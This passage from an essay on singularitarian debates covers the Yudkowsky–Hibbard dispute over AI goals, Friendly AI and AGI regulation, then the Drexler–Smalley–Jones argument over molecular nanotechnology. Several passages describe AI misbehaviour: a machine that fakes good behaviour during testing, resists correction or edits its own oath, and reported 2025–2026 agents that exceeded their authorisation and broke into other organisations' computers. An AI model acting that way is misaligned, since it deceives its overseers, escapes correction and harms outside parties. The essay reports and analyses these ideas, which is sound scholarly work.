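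Many different rules can fit the same training examples. A black-and-white picture of three by three pixels can take 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, forms, and there are 2<sup>512</sup> ways to sort these into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels 100 of the pictures, 2<sup>412</sup> ways still fit, a number with 125 digits. Yudkowsky's own example had 65,536 pixels. The rule a machine adopts depends on how it generalises, and a larger network that generalised in the same way would make the same mistake.

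This answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction, and his own design provides a more direct answer. In the 2001 version, a simple machine learned what happiness looked like, and a much cleverer one then had to pursue whatever the simple machine classed as happiness. The cleverer machine could know that a smiley face was not a person and still count it as a success, because the simple machine's judgement defined its goal.

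By then Hibbard had replaced hard-wiring with a machine that would keep learning what happiness was, guided by whether people agreed with it. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version, which would average happiness over everyone so that it could not raise its score by adding people, and would give the dead the lowest possible score so that it could not raise the average by killing the unhappy. Yudkowsky thought the change made no difference, since the machine could now make tiny loudspeakers that said yes. He refused to discuss the details, which was a pity, because they were attempts to deal with the sort of failure he was warning about.

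He also argued that a perfect definition of a smile would not be enough, because a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A commenter on *Magical Categories* pointed out that a machine that expected to be able to do this later would have a strong reason to behave well in the meantime, and even to tell its programmers that it had understood what they really wanted. Its good behaviour during testing would therefore be poor evidence that its goals were good.

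In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a mistake, though not the one Yudkowsky had accused him of. His design was flawed because the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected Yudkowsky's smiley-face objection but called that dispute moot. His list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, records that in December 2012 he won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best paper on AGI safety at a conference, and became a research associate there.

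### Two designs for a Friendly AI

Yudkowsky first proposed a remedy in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which set out to describe the design features that a benevolent machine would need. Its main idea was that the machine should treat what programmers say about its goal as evidence about the goal, not as its definition. If programmers told an ordinary maximiser to make people smile and later said that this wasn't what they meant, it would have no reason to accept the correction, since doing so would produce fewer smiles. A Friendly machine would treat the correction as new information about the goal it already had. It would also allow for the possibility that its programmers had built some of their own errors into it.

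The design did not specify what makes a correction right. Hibbard complained that the institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so anyone could interpret them as they liked. By 2006 Yudkowsky could not think offhand of a positive proposal in the document that he would still call correct, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

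In his next proposal, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky tried to say where the right answer would come from. He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. For example, someone who chooses box A because she thinks it contains a diamond in one sense wants box B, if that is where the diamond is. The superintelligence would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. In the dispute with Hibbard, Yudkowsky explained what had led him to this idea. A trainer who labels pictures as smiles might label some of them differently if he knew more, so a machine that copied his labels perfectly would also copy his mistakes.

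The proposal describes what the machine should calculate but not how. People's choices are often inconsistent, and different ways of "improving" a person might lead to different wishes. It is also unclear how much agreement among billions of people would be enough, or what should happen to a minority. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought the proposal better than the earlier guidelines but complained that it still neglected politics before the Singularity. Years later, in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he pointed out that the proposal assumed a machine could learn human values, which he had been saying himself. He was more afraid of a machine that learned the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominated everyone else for them.

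### Who would make the builders comply?

Even a finished design would protect nobody if another group built a different one. *Creating Friendly AI* predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called this passage a fundamental error. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the danger of unregulated AI, not on having all the answers. The challenge was useful, but Yudkowsky's own designs would have failed a similar test, because nobody could have built a machine from them.

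In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know who except a government could enforce its design. The first plan looks less absurd if takeoff is fast, because a regulator could hardly act within days, whereas governments would have time to pass laws if progress took years.

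James Hughes argued for regulating AGI by law in a talk to singularitarians at their Summit in September 2007. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) agreed that AGI was likely within fifty years and probably very dangerous. He liked the Friendly AI project but did not trust it to be enough, because a machine's motives could drift. He illustrated this with a cartoon in which a robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "honor" not to kill anyone, then slips away to edit the entry. Omohundro's argument suggests that a machine with a clear goal would protect it from such changes, so drift is more of a worry for machines with untidy, conflicting motives. People also have conflicting motives, and Hughes thought that humans with greatly increased intelligence would need watching too.

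Hughes began with an existing danger, the Storm worm, a program that had infected up to two million computers and was attacking researchers who tried to examine it. He wanted governments and security companies to extend their defences against such programs to machine intelligence that might emerge or escape, and an international body to watch for it. One precedent was the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some forty countries restricted trade in certain software and supercomputers. He also proposed government ownership of the most powerful AIs and licences, similar to driving licences, for dangerous abilities. He even suggested that some technology might have to be banned.

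Hughes saw that the main difficulty with his scheme was that the monitors would probably need powerful AI of their own, and someone would have to keep control of it. The scheme also had too little detail to pass Yudkowsky's test. But it did not depend on one small group being both first and right. Hughes mocked the idea that "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory would solve all the world's problems.

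### Astronomical waste

A ban or a licensing system would delay superintelligence, and many singularitarians thought delay would be very harmful. Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) begins with a reason to think the harm is even greater. Stars are burning energy that a future civilisation could use, and by his conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling our part of the universe prevents a hundred trillion possible human lives.

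Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose a civilisation could use the stars for a billion years. It would lose 1 per cent of that time to a delay of ten million years, and all of it to extinction. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth as much, on average, as avoiding a delay of ten million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so he put the equivalent delay at over ten million years.

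The result depends on counting people who do not yet exist. There were about 6.3 billion people in 2003, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 63 million of them on average. About that many people die every fourteen months, by Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day. If a superintelligence would put an end to death, someone who cared only about people already alive should therefore accept a delay of about fourteen months for that extra safety, rather than ten million years. Bostrom was counting as a utilitarian, who adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. Many people would not count this way, and the paper's arithmetic is not a reason to do so.

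In October 2007 commenters discussed the paper on Carrico's blog, under *The Superlative Summary* (2007). One, signing himself "Utilitarian", found the paper convincing. Jim Fehlinger objected that talk of existential risk based on "extremely, extremely dubious technological projections" was an invitation to fanaticism. He quoted an interview with Bertrand Russell, who said that people should act only on what is probably true if it would be disastrous to be mistaken. Russell said that burning heretics might have been a good deed if the persecutors' theology had been completely true, but that the slightest doubt was reason enough not to do it.

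Utilitarian replied that this principle would rule out most political action, since the chance that one person's efforts change a policy is usually closer to 0.00001 than to 0.5. It would also rule out funding malaria research. Fehlinger then quoted Russell's definition of a fanatic as someone who thinks one matter outweighs everything else. Utilitarian answered that if a million dollars would save a hundred times as many lives in Botswana as in San Francisco, all of it should go to Botswana. Most people might call that fanatical, Utilitarian said, but it required no hatred of anyone.

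Russell's principle is good for deciding whether to burn people but poor for deciding whether to give to charity, so each man was right about his own examples. But Utilitarian didn't deal with the main difficulty, which is that with stakes as large as Bostrom's, a project with one chance in a trillion of helping could still outrank every ordinary good cause, however much one doubted the technology. The probability of helping therefore has to be reasonably high in itself, whatever the stakes. Utilitarian asked Fehlinger for his probabilities, and Fehlinger said that a number would only give a false sense of precision. He made an exception for the idea that an amateur might accidentally create an AI over his Christmas holidays, which he put at "a fat zero", and Utilitarian agreed. Utilitarian offered to pay for a professional survey of what AI researchers thought, which would have been a better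 way to continue.

### Can anyone guarantee how software will behave?

A writer on a blog of The New Atlantis, a journal sceptical of transhumanism, thought the whole search for a Friendly design was foolish. The writer, who had studied AI and software verification, said that anyone with a basic grasp of these subjects would laugh at the idea of guaranteeing how highly complex software will behave, let alone that it will be "friendly". Anissimov's website had caught malware, and he had remarked that he knew nothing about viruses. The writer argued that if engineers could not keep malware off a simple blog, they could not expect to control machines that rewrote minds and societies.

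This is too strong as a general rule. In 2009 a team in Australia proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. But seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and its makers could write its specification. Nobody has a specification for "friendly", which is the difficulty Yudkowsky illustrated with smiles. The writer and Yudkowsky therefore agreed about much of the danger. Yudkowsky thought that someone would build the machine anyway, so the problem had to be solved first. The writer replied that the Singularity was not inevitable and that people could choose not to bring it about.

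In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that AI agents had acted outside their authorisation, sometimes breaking into other organisations' computers. Most were working on tasks people had given them, which fits Omohundro's claim that ordinary goals can make forbidden means useful. The models behind such agents are also good at explaining what people want, as Hibbard expected, but this did not reliably stop the agents from doing something else. This is much better evidence for the danger than anyone had in the 2000s. However, people discovered these incidents and could still shut the systems down, so the incidents do not show whether a more capable machine would keep a mistaken goal and successfully resist correction.

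## Could molecular machines do what was promised?

A superintelligence would need some way to act on the physical world, and singularitarians usually assumed it would use Drexler's molecular nanotechnology. Kurzweil also expected molecular machines to connect brains with computers. Most scientists ignored these plans, but a few chemists and physicists worked through the designs and argued with the designs' supporters about chemical bonds, friction and the stickiness of proteins.

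### Building with a mechanical arm

Drexler set out the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they collide in the right way. Drexler proposed fixing a reactive molecule to the end of a tiny mechanical arm and pressing it against a chosen spot on the object being built. He called this mechanosynthesis. In one of his examples, the tool carries a reactive group that ends in carbon. The arm pushes the group into a strained bond on the surface, twists through 90 degrees to break one of the bonds between the carbon and the tool, then pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon on the surface.

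The arm has to be stiff because heat makes everything jitter. If *s* is its stiffness, *T* the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> Boltzmann's constant, the typical displacement of its tip is

√(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*s*).

Drexler wanted gears, bearings and arms of diamond or something nearly as stiff, which his supporters called "diamondoid", because softer parts would jitter too much. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), while one a hundred times softer jitters by 0.2 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the softer arm would often hit the wrong one.

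Drexler calculated that a moving part a million times smaller can work a million times as often, and he expected each arm to perform about a million operations a second. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, gave the example of building a new pancreas, which would need at least 80 billion cells of about 10<sup>14</sup> atoms each. Even at a million atoms a second, one arm would take some 250 billion years, and finishing in a day would take about 90 trillion arms. Drexler's early solution was an assembler that could build another assembler. Starting from one, 47 doublings would produce enough arms.

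Self-copying assemblers also gave rise to the fear of gray goo, and Drexler's side later dropped the free-roaming kind. In *Nanobots Not Needed*, Treder (2005) announced for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that modern plans did not include them. The newer design was a nanofactory, a machine that might fit on a desk. Conveyors would bring molecules to fixed arms, and larger arms would join small parts into bigger ones. A nanofactory could still make more nanofactories, as well as medical nanorobots that would travel through the blood, repair cells and destroy viruses.

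### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared a Nobel prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers could never work. A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a very small space, and he thought a machine would need a finger to control each of them. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger would not come off when the machine had to place it.

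Drexler answered in an open letter, which opens the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), a feature in Chemical & Engineering News. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so don't need to be held individually. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules in cells, also work without fingers.

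Smalley focused on the enzymes and posed a dilemma. He agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but it would need water, so it could not make anything that water destroys, or silicon, steel and most other materials of modern technology. If the assembler worked without water, he argued, Drexler needed to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody had seen. The Foresight Institute presented Smalley's agreement about enzymes as a concession, though it was only half of his dilemma. Drexler rejected both options. His nanofactories would contain no enzymes. They would work dry, and they would be accurate because they would bring molecules together only where a reaction was wanted.

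In his last letter, Smalley wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Drexler had said that in such cases engineers could choose other conditions or another product. Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

Drexler was right about the fingers, since a tool does not have to grip every atom and can release its cargo if the workpiece holds the cargo more strongly than the tool does. Smalley was also mistaken about enzymes. Chemists had found in the 1980s that many enzymes work in solvents with almost no water. The length of the list was a much better objection. Drexler had written earlier in the exchange that his analysis had survived ten years of scrutiny, but he had no experiment to cite. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research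 on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, the physicist Philip Moriarty said in a 2005 public debate that nobody had yet done even the most basic step, pulling a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface.

A short list of reliable reactions would not rule out every version of the plan, since a factory that made only diamond parts might need only a handful. But in *Engines of Creation* Drexler had promised "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", which would require a very long list. When Jones mocked the idea of making "a Stradivarius or a steak", Anissimov called the idea a red herring that nobody believed any more. Jones replied in *Nanotechnology and the singularitarians* by quoting Drexler's book.

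Smalley and Drexler both had public policy in mind. Smalley had campaigned for the American nanotechnology programme and thought that frightening stories threatened its support. He ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children. He had just read essays by thirty Houston-area students, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. Drexler thought it more dangerous to tell the public that the technology was impossible, because a country that believed this might let a rival develop it first.

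### Machines in warm water

Jones accepted that nanomachines are possible, since every living cell is full of them. In *Soft Machines* (2004) and the *Spectrum* article, he argued that the cell's machines work on quite different principles from Drexler's, and that a rigid machine would perform badly in the conditions that suit them.

Brownian motion, the random movement that comes from collisions with water molecules, is one such condition. A particle of diameter *d* in a liquid of viscosity *η* drifts along any one axis by a typical distance of √(2*Dt*) in time *t*, where

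*D* = *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/(3π*ηd*).

For a particle 100 nanometres across in water at body temperature, *D* is about 6.5 square micrometres a second, so it drifts about 3.6 micrometres in one second, or 36 times its own width. A robot one micrometre across, which is nearer to what Anissimov had in mind, would drift only about 1.1 micrometres in the same time. The agitation is a greater problem for the robot's small working parts and for the molecules it has to catch.

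Water also behaves as if it were extremely thick at this scale. If a diamond sphere 100 nanometres across were swimming at a millimetre a second and its motor stopped, it would coast for about 0.003 nanometres, a small fraction of the width of an atom. Designers therefore cannot use momentum as they do in flywheels and vehicles. Surfaces attract one another strongly. Proteins stick to almost anything, so they might coat a nanorobot and jam its gears. Even the diamond may not keep its shape, because atoms at the surface have fewer neighbours than those inside the crystal, and the outer layers may rearrange as a result.

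Cells exploit these conditions. Their parts assemble themselves because random motion keeps bringing them together until the right surfaces stick. Molecules reach their destinations by diffusion, so a cell can do without many of the conveyors in Drexler's designs. Many biological motors depend on thermal noise. Roughly speaking, a random jolt moves the motor forward, and the motor then uses chemical energy to avoid slipping back. A rigid motor has to resist the same jolts. Jones suspected that rigid machines might work only in a vacuum and at low temperatures, in which case their economic importance would be "virtually nil".

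### "Research challenges, not showstoppers"

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the leading designers of diamond nanomachines after Drexler, sent *Spectrum* a short reply, *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008). They called the problems "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" and listed what they considered nine errors in the article. Jones answered all nine the following February in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*.

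They wrote that the gears would sit inside sealed housings, safe from proteins. Jones pointed out that a computer chip survives in a dirty office because only electrical signals have to go in and out. A medical nanorobot would have to exchange molecules with the body through an opening that let in only the right ones, and he had seen no convincing design for such an opening.

They also wrote that engineers could already make surfaces that proteins don't stick to. Jones knew these coatings, which are brushes of a water-soluble polymer. They worked well in the laboratory but poorly in the body, which soon cleared even drug capsules coated with them. Diamond coatings on implants were harmless because the proteins that stick to them are mostly albumin, which is less likely than other blood proteins to start a clot.

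Experiments supported Freitas and Merkle on friction, showing that two rigid crystal surfaces can slide over each other with almost no resistance when their atoms don't line up. Jones accepted this but doubted that it would hold for whole machines, because small diamond parts are much floppier than a solid block. He asked for simulations. On the stability of diamond, he cited calculations in which the surfaces of particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged spontaneously. Freitas and Merkle held that most diamond particles stay intact if their surfaces are properly treated. Only more calculations or experiments could settle either point.

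Their last complaint was that diamond nanomachinery had received "zero years" of intense research. Jones pointed out that both men had held research jobs in the field, and that more than 1,300 papers had cited a 1990 report by IBM's Don Eigler on moving single atoms with a microscope. But few of those papers were about diamond machines, so the complaint had some merit.

Jones's physical objections apply mainly to robots in the bloodstream. A nanofactory could keep its machinery in a vacuum, as Anissimov pointed out in the comments on Jones's *Coming soon (or not)*. Jones's objection to the factory was mostly its cost. He argued that cooling it would be expensive and would help little unless it was very cold, since the jitter depends on the square root of the temperature and liquid nitrogen only halves it. Anissimov replied that a nearly automatic factory making solar cells and more factories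 would pay for itself even if it needed liquid helium. Jones answered that the price of machinery mostly reflects the cost of the research behind it, which kept rising in the semiconductor industry. Anissimov responded that chip-making equipment, unlike a nanofactory, cannot copy itself.

Software suggests that each was partly right. A copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, but companies still charge enough to recover the cost of writing the program, at least until a competitor or a volunteer gives something similar away. Anissimov's argument would hold for a factory that already existed, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could build the first one.

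They also disagreed about what cells prove. Anissimov thought that biological machines made mechanical ones more plausible. Jones said this had been a fair inference fifteen years earlier, when biologists knew less about how the cell's machines worked. Since then, biologists had worked out the structures of many of these machines and watched single molecules work, and had not found miniature gearboxes. Anissimov wrote that he felt mechanical nanotechnology was probably possible, and Jones asked why that feeling was an argument.

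### Impossible, not this way, or not by 2030

Smalley claimed that nobody could ever build an assembler, while Jones claimed that rigid diamond machines were a bad route to advanced nanotechnology and that nothing of the kind would arrive on Kurzweil's timetable. People on both sides treated these claims as the same. *Spectrum* said on its contents page that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics", although Jones had not written that. The Foresight Institute caught the mistake and quoted page 215 of *Soft Machines*, where Jones said he did not think Drexler's approach fundamentally contradicted any physical law. He repeated in his answer to Freitas and Merkle that none of his objections proved the approach impossible. "Not showstoppers" is therefore a good reply to Smalley but does not answer Jones, who thought that engineers would find other routes easier.

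Supporters tended to treat the possibility of molecular manufacturing as a reason to expect it soon. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* said that molecular manufacturing broke no physical law and that its products were probably a few decades away, but the first claim is no evidence for the second. In 1999 Yudkowsky reported that Drexler's rough estimate had been 2015, and offered 2010 as his own latest date. Jones also went beyond his evidence when he wrote that none of the current research was likely to produce the singularitarians' "rapture" in the next century, since no calculation about friction or Brownian motion supports a forecast that long.

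Drexler and Jones disagreed less about the route to molecular machines than their supporters did. Drexler's first paper on the subject, in 1981, had proposed starting with engineered proteins. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones also favoured starting with soft materials such as DNA. The two differed over whether soft machines could then build hard ones. Jones thought it "completely unclear" how anyone would make that transition, but could not rule it out on technical grounds.

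### Two outside tests

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress ordered one in its 2003 law on nanotechnology research. The National Research Council published the result in 2006 as part of *A Matter of Size*. Its committee found that theorists could calculate how such manufacturing systems might perform, but nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would achieve in practice. This left Smalley's question about the length of the list open. The committee recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations, which neither side had.

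Moriarty, of the University of Nottingham, had criticised mechanosynthesis in detail in a 2004 debate with one of its supporters, and his correspondence with Freitas led him to test it. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally*, a British research council gave him £1.53 million for five years from October 2008.

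Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues had simulated the reactions in advance. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines one of their papers. The tool was a small diamond-like cage with two germanium atoms at the tip, which held a pair of carbon atoms. When the tool touched a diamond surface, the pair bonded to it readily and released about 3 electronvolts of energy. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and tearing the carbon pair off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. In the simulations, the germanium tool took the carbon back four times out of five, and a silicon version did so every time. This is the sticky finger problem that Smalley had described. At one success in five, the chance of placing ten pairs in a row is about one in ten million. In a later paper, the same group claimed that the germanium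 tool worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

Moriarty planned to try such reactions with an atomic force microscope in a very high vacuum. The microscope measures the force between a sharp tip and the atoms below it, so researchers can use it to see the surface and to push on it. His group never tested the reactions on diamond. After ten months it had only a few images, which were too blurred to show whether an atom had moved. Moriarty told titotal that the tip caused much of the trouble. On silicon, a researcher can restore a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back.

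The group then switched to silicon and had more success. Atoms on one common silicon surface sit in tilted pairs, with one atom higher than the other. The group brought the tip close to the lower atom and pulled it up, flipping the pair with mechanical force alone. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) notes that only pulling worked on clean silicon, although a later experiment flipped pairs of lead atoms by pushing. Flipping a pair proves that a tip can switch chosen atoms between two positions, but it adds no atoms to the surface. The diamond attempt is equally limited as evidence against Drexler, because it failed before the group could test the chemistry.

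### What people can build now

The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led, had hoped to run many assembly tools in parallel by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. By the time titotal wrote, the group had apparently been inactive for a decade. He judged research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and guessed that a nanofactory was at least sixty years away, if one was possible at all. Moriarty told him that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

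Work on silicon had continued, however. *Atomic White-Out* (2017) describes the first controlled transfer of a single hydrogen atom from a microscope tip to a chosen site on a silicon surface. Researchers had long been able to remove hydrogen from such surfaces to make patterns for electronic devices, and now they could also correct a mistake by putting hydrogen back. In May 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reported similar work with carbon. In the inverted mode, molecules of known structure on a flat surface serve as the tip, which avoids much of the trouble that Moriarty had with his. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) covered the two elementary operations, adding an atom to a surface and removing one. Researchers now study mechanosynthesis experimentally, which they did not when Drexler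 and Smalley argued about it, and the list of reactions has begun to grow.

Mechanosynthesis is still very far from manufacturing. Moriarty told Open Philanthropy (2014) that the main obstacles included making larger objects, working quickly and correcting errors. A solid cube of diamond one micrometre wide, about the size of one medical nanorobot, contains some 176 billion atoms. A microscope that placed one atom every second would need about 5,600 years to build it. Self-copying tools were supposed to solve the speed problem, but nobody has made one by mechanosynthesis.

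Soft machines have done much better. In 2022 Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich described a rotary motor made of folded DNA. An alternating electric field biases the rotor's random movements so that it turns in one direction, much as Jones said a motor in water should work. In 2024 researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm tested a DNA structure that hides cell-killing protein fragments in healthy tissue and exposes them in tumours, which are more acidic. In mice it reduced tumour growth by up to 70 per cent. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory in Seattle reported designing enzymes from scratch that could split a common type of chemical bond.

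The most useful devices are simpler. Fatty capsules roughly 100 nanometres across carried the RNA in several Covid-19 vaccines, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used similar ones to deliver a gene-editing treatment designed for a single baby. These capsules reach the liver because a protein in the blood sticks to them and liver cells take in whatever carries that protein. The stickiness that would clog a nanorobot's gears helps to deliver the drug. Jones predicted better drug-delivery devices in 2009, and the field has moved in that direction. But DNA and protein machines cannot build a diamond gear or a steel spring, so they do not yet offer a route to the general-purpose factory Drexler wanted.

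Jones had complained that the case for nanotechnology ended in an appeal to miraculous outside help. Anissimov denied that he was relying on a superintelligence to solve its problems, but by the 2020s others openly were. Yudkowsky described an AI that would kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", and titotal wrote his essay in response. Like Kelly, titotal expected experiments to remain slow even for a very capable AI, because someone has to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong, and accurate simulations can take weeks. One commenter thought this missed the point, since a million superintelligences with a willing country to work for them could do far more research than people ever had. In that case, the commenter put the chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory at about even, but the chance that it would use diamond at only about 5 per cent. Titotal's own estimate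 for diamond machines was between zero and 10 per cent.

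## What did computer and brain scientists object to?

By the 2020s, most people who still hoped for Drexler's factory expected a superintelligence to invent it. Many computer and brain scientists who looked at the singularitarians' plans doubted that anyone would build a superintelligence soon, though few thought it impossible. They had quite different reasons, and some would not have accepted the reasons others gave.

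The June 2008 issue of the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum, which carried Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks and Jones's attack on diamond nanomachines, collected many of these reasons. According to its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editors mostly chose contributors who had not publicly taken a side. The journalist John Horgan and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote about consciousness, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote about the future of machine intelligence. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised how singularitarians extrapolate, and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold also contributed. Sally Adee reported on a project to map the human brain, and a "who's who" sorted well-known figures into believers, atheists and agnostics. Vinge wrote the closing piece.

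Glenn Zorpette, who wrote the introduction, was less neutral than his selection. Kurzweil expected some people then alive to live indefinitely, and Zorpette first answered, without giving an argument, that "we all know it's wrong". But he called the brain a very powerful and very odd computer, and thought engineers would eventually recreate consciousness in a machine. He objected mainly to a timetable that was convenient for people who were afraid of dying.

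### Rules and know-how

In the comments on Carrico's post *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), a reader asked Jim Fehlinger for the most serious technical criticism of the singularitarians' AI. Fehlinger recommended the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and pasted several pages of Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992).

Dreyfus attacked the belief that all reasoning is a kind of calculation. He traced it to Plato, who held that anything people cannot state as explicit instructions is only belief, not knowledge. Leibniz later hoped to give every concept a number so that people could settle disagreements by calculation. Dreyfus thought Marvin Minsky and the other founders of AI had inherited this hope. They stored facts about the world as symbols and wrote rules for manipulating them, an approach now called "good old-fashioned AI".

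Dreyfus's main objection was that a program cannot use rules alone to determine which rules apply. A program with a million facts needs a rule to pick out the relevant ones, then another rule for when to use the first, and so on. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress by relying on know-how, which they have never put into words. Recognising a chair, for example, involves knowing how bodies bend, that people get tired, and what furniture is for, and each of these makes sense only in the context of other human activities. He thought it hopeless to write all of this down.

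AI researchers took this badly. At a RAND Corporation meeting on an early version of the criticism, one participant tried to defend Dreyfus's conclusion that people and machines should work together. Seymour Papert of MIT answered, "I protest vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good." Allen Newell and Herbert Simon replied more seriously that nobody had suggested another way to produce intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea Dreyfus later admitted was unconvincing.

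Dreyfus never claimed to have proved that symbolic AI was impossible, and his argument does not apply to machines that work differently. Fehlinger knew this, and pointed out that Kurzweil expected to imitate the nervous system, which Fehlinger found less implausible, and that Eugen Leitl had always criticised the symbolic approach. But he predicted that the "symbol-juggling" intelligence he attributed to the Singularity Institute would never happen. The attribution was partly unfair, since Yudkowsky was just as scornful of Lenat's database of typed-in facts.

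Dreyfus has turned out to be right about the method, since language models acquire their common sense from examples rather than having it written down for them. But he would not have expected them to run on ordinary computers, or to learn a great deal about chairs without having bodies or getting tired. He and his brother had also doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do. In 1992 they illustrated this doubt with the story of a network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, sixteen years before Yudkowsky used the story against Hibbard.

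### Copying a brain that nobody understands

Horgan's article in *Spectrum* focused on the neural code, the rules by which electrical pulses in nerve cells represent perceptions and memories. Nobody had deciphered it, and Horgan thought it might be partly unique to each person. This is a strong objection to reading or editing memories, but a weaker one to uploading. People can copy a computer file without knowing how to interpret it, and an accurate enough simulation of a brain would use its code whether or not anyone understood it, although it is difficult to know how accurate the simulation would have to be.

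Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, gave the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells. In 1986 scientists published its complete wiring diagram, with about 6,000 chemical synapses, the junctions through which one cell signals to another. More than two decades later, scientists still had no working model of how this tiny nervous system functions. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how strongly, and the strengths keep changing. Koch and Tononi simulated brain tissue themselves, and they did not expect such models to lead to a conscious machine in the next few decades.

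A later result is more encouraging for uploaders. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a simple computer model from the wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain. They treated every neuron alike, apart from its connections and whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing cells, it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. Researchers can evidently learn more from wiring than the worm research implied, at least about simple reflexes, but the model is not a copy of the fly.

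Kurzweil thought the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome that specifies it is short. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each carries two bits because there are four possible letters, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Much of this is repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, the equivalent of about a million lines of code.

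The biologist PZ Myers replied in August 2010 in a blog post called "Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain". He argued that the genome specifies proteins, not a plan of the brain. The brain develops from those proteins as cells divide, migrate and signal to one another, so anyone deriving it from the genome would have to work out all of those interactions. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He meant only to put a limit on how much information the brain's design contains. He expected researchers to understand the design by studying brains, and to do so in two decades, not the one Myers had mentioned.

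Kurzweil's limit is a reasonable estimate of information but a poor measure of difficulty. The rules of Go fit on a page, but no program beat one of the best players until 2016. Myers could add that the million lines are instructions to an embryo, which supplies a lot of complicated chemistry. But a programmer can now define and train a small language model in several hundred lines, so a short learning procedure can produce something very complicated.

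In 2011 Anissimov gave the usual answer to such arguments in a reply to a sceptical Forbes column, asking whether engineers had needed to copy a bird to fly, a fish to build a submarine or a horse to make a car. These examples show that copying the brain may be unnecessary, but not that another design would be easier to find. Language models, which borrow little from the brain beyond the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections, did turn out to be easier to develop than a copy of the brain. Horgan's and Myers's doubts have therefore held up much better against uploading than against AI.

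### Intelligence without consciousness

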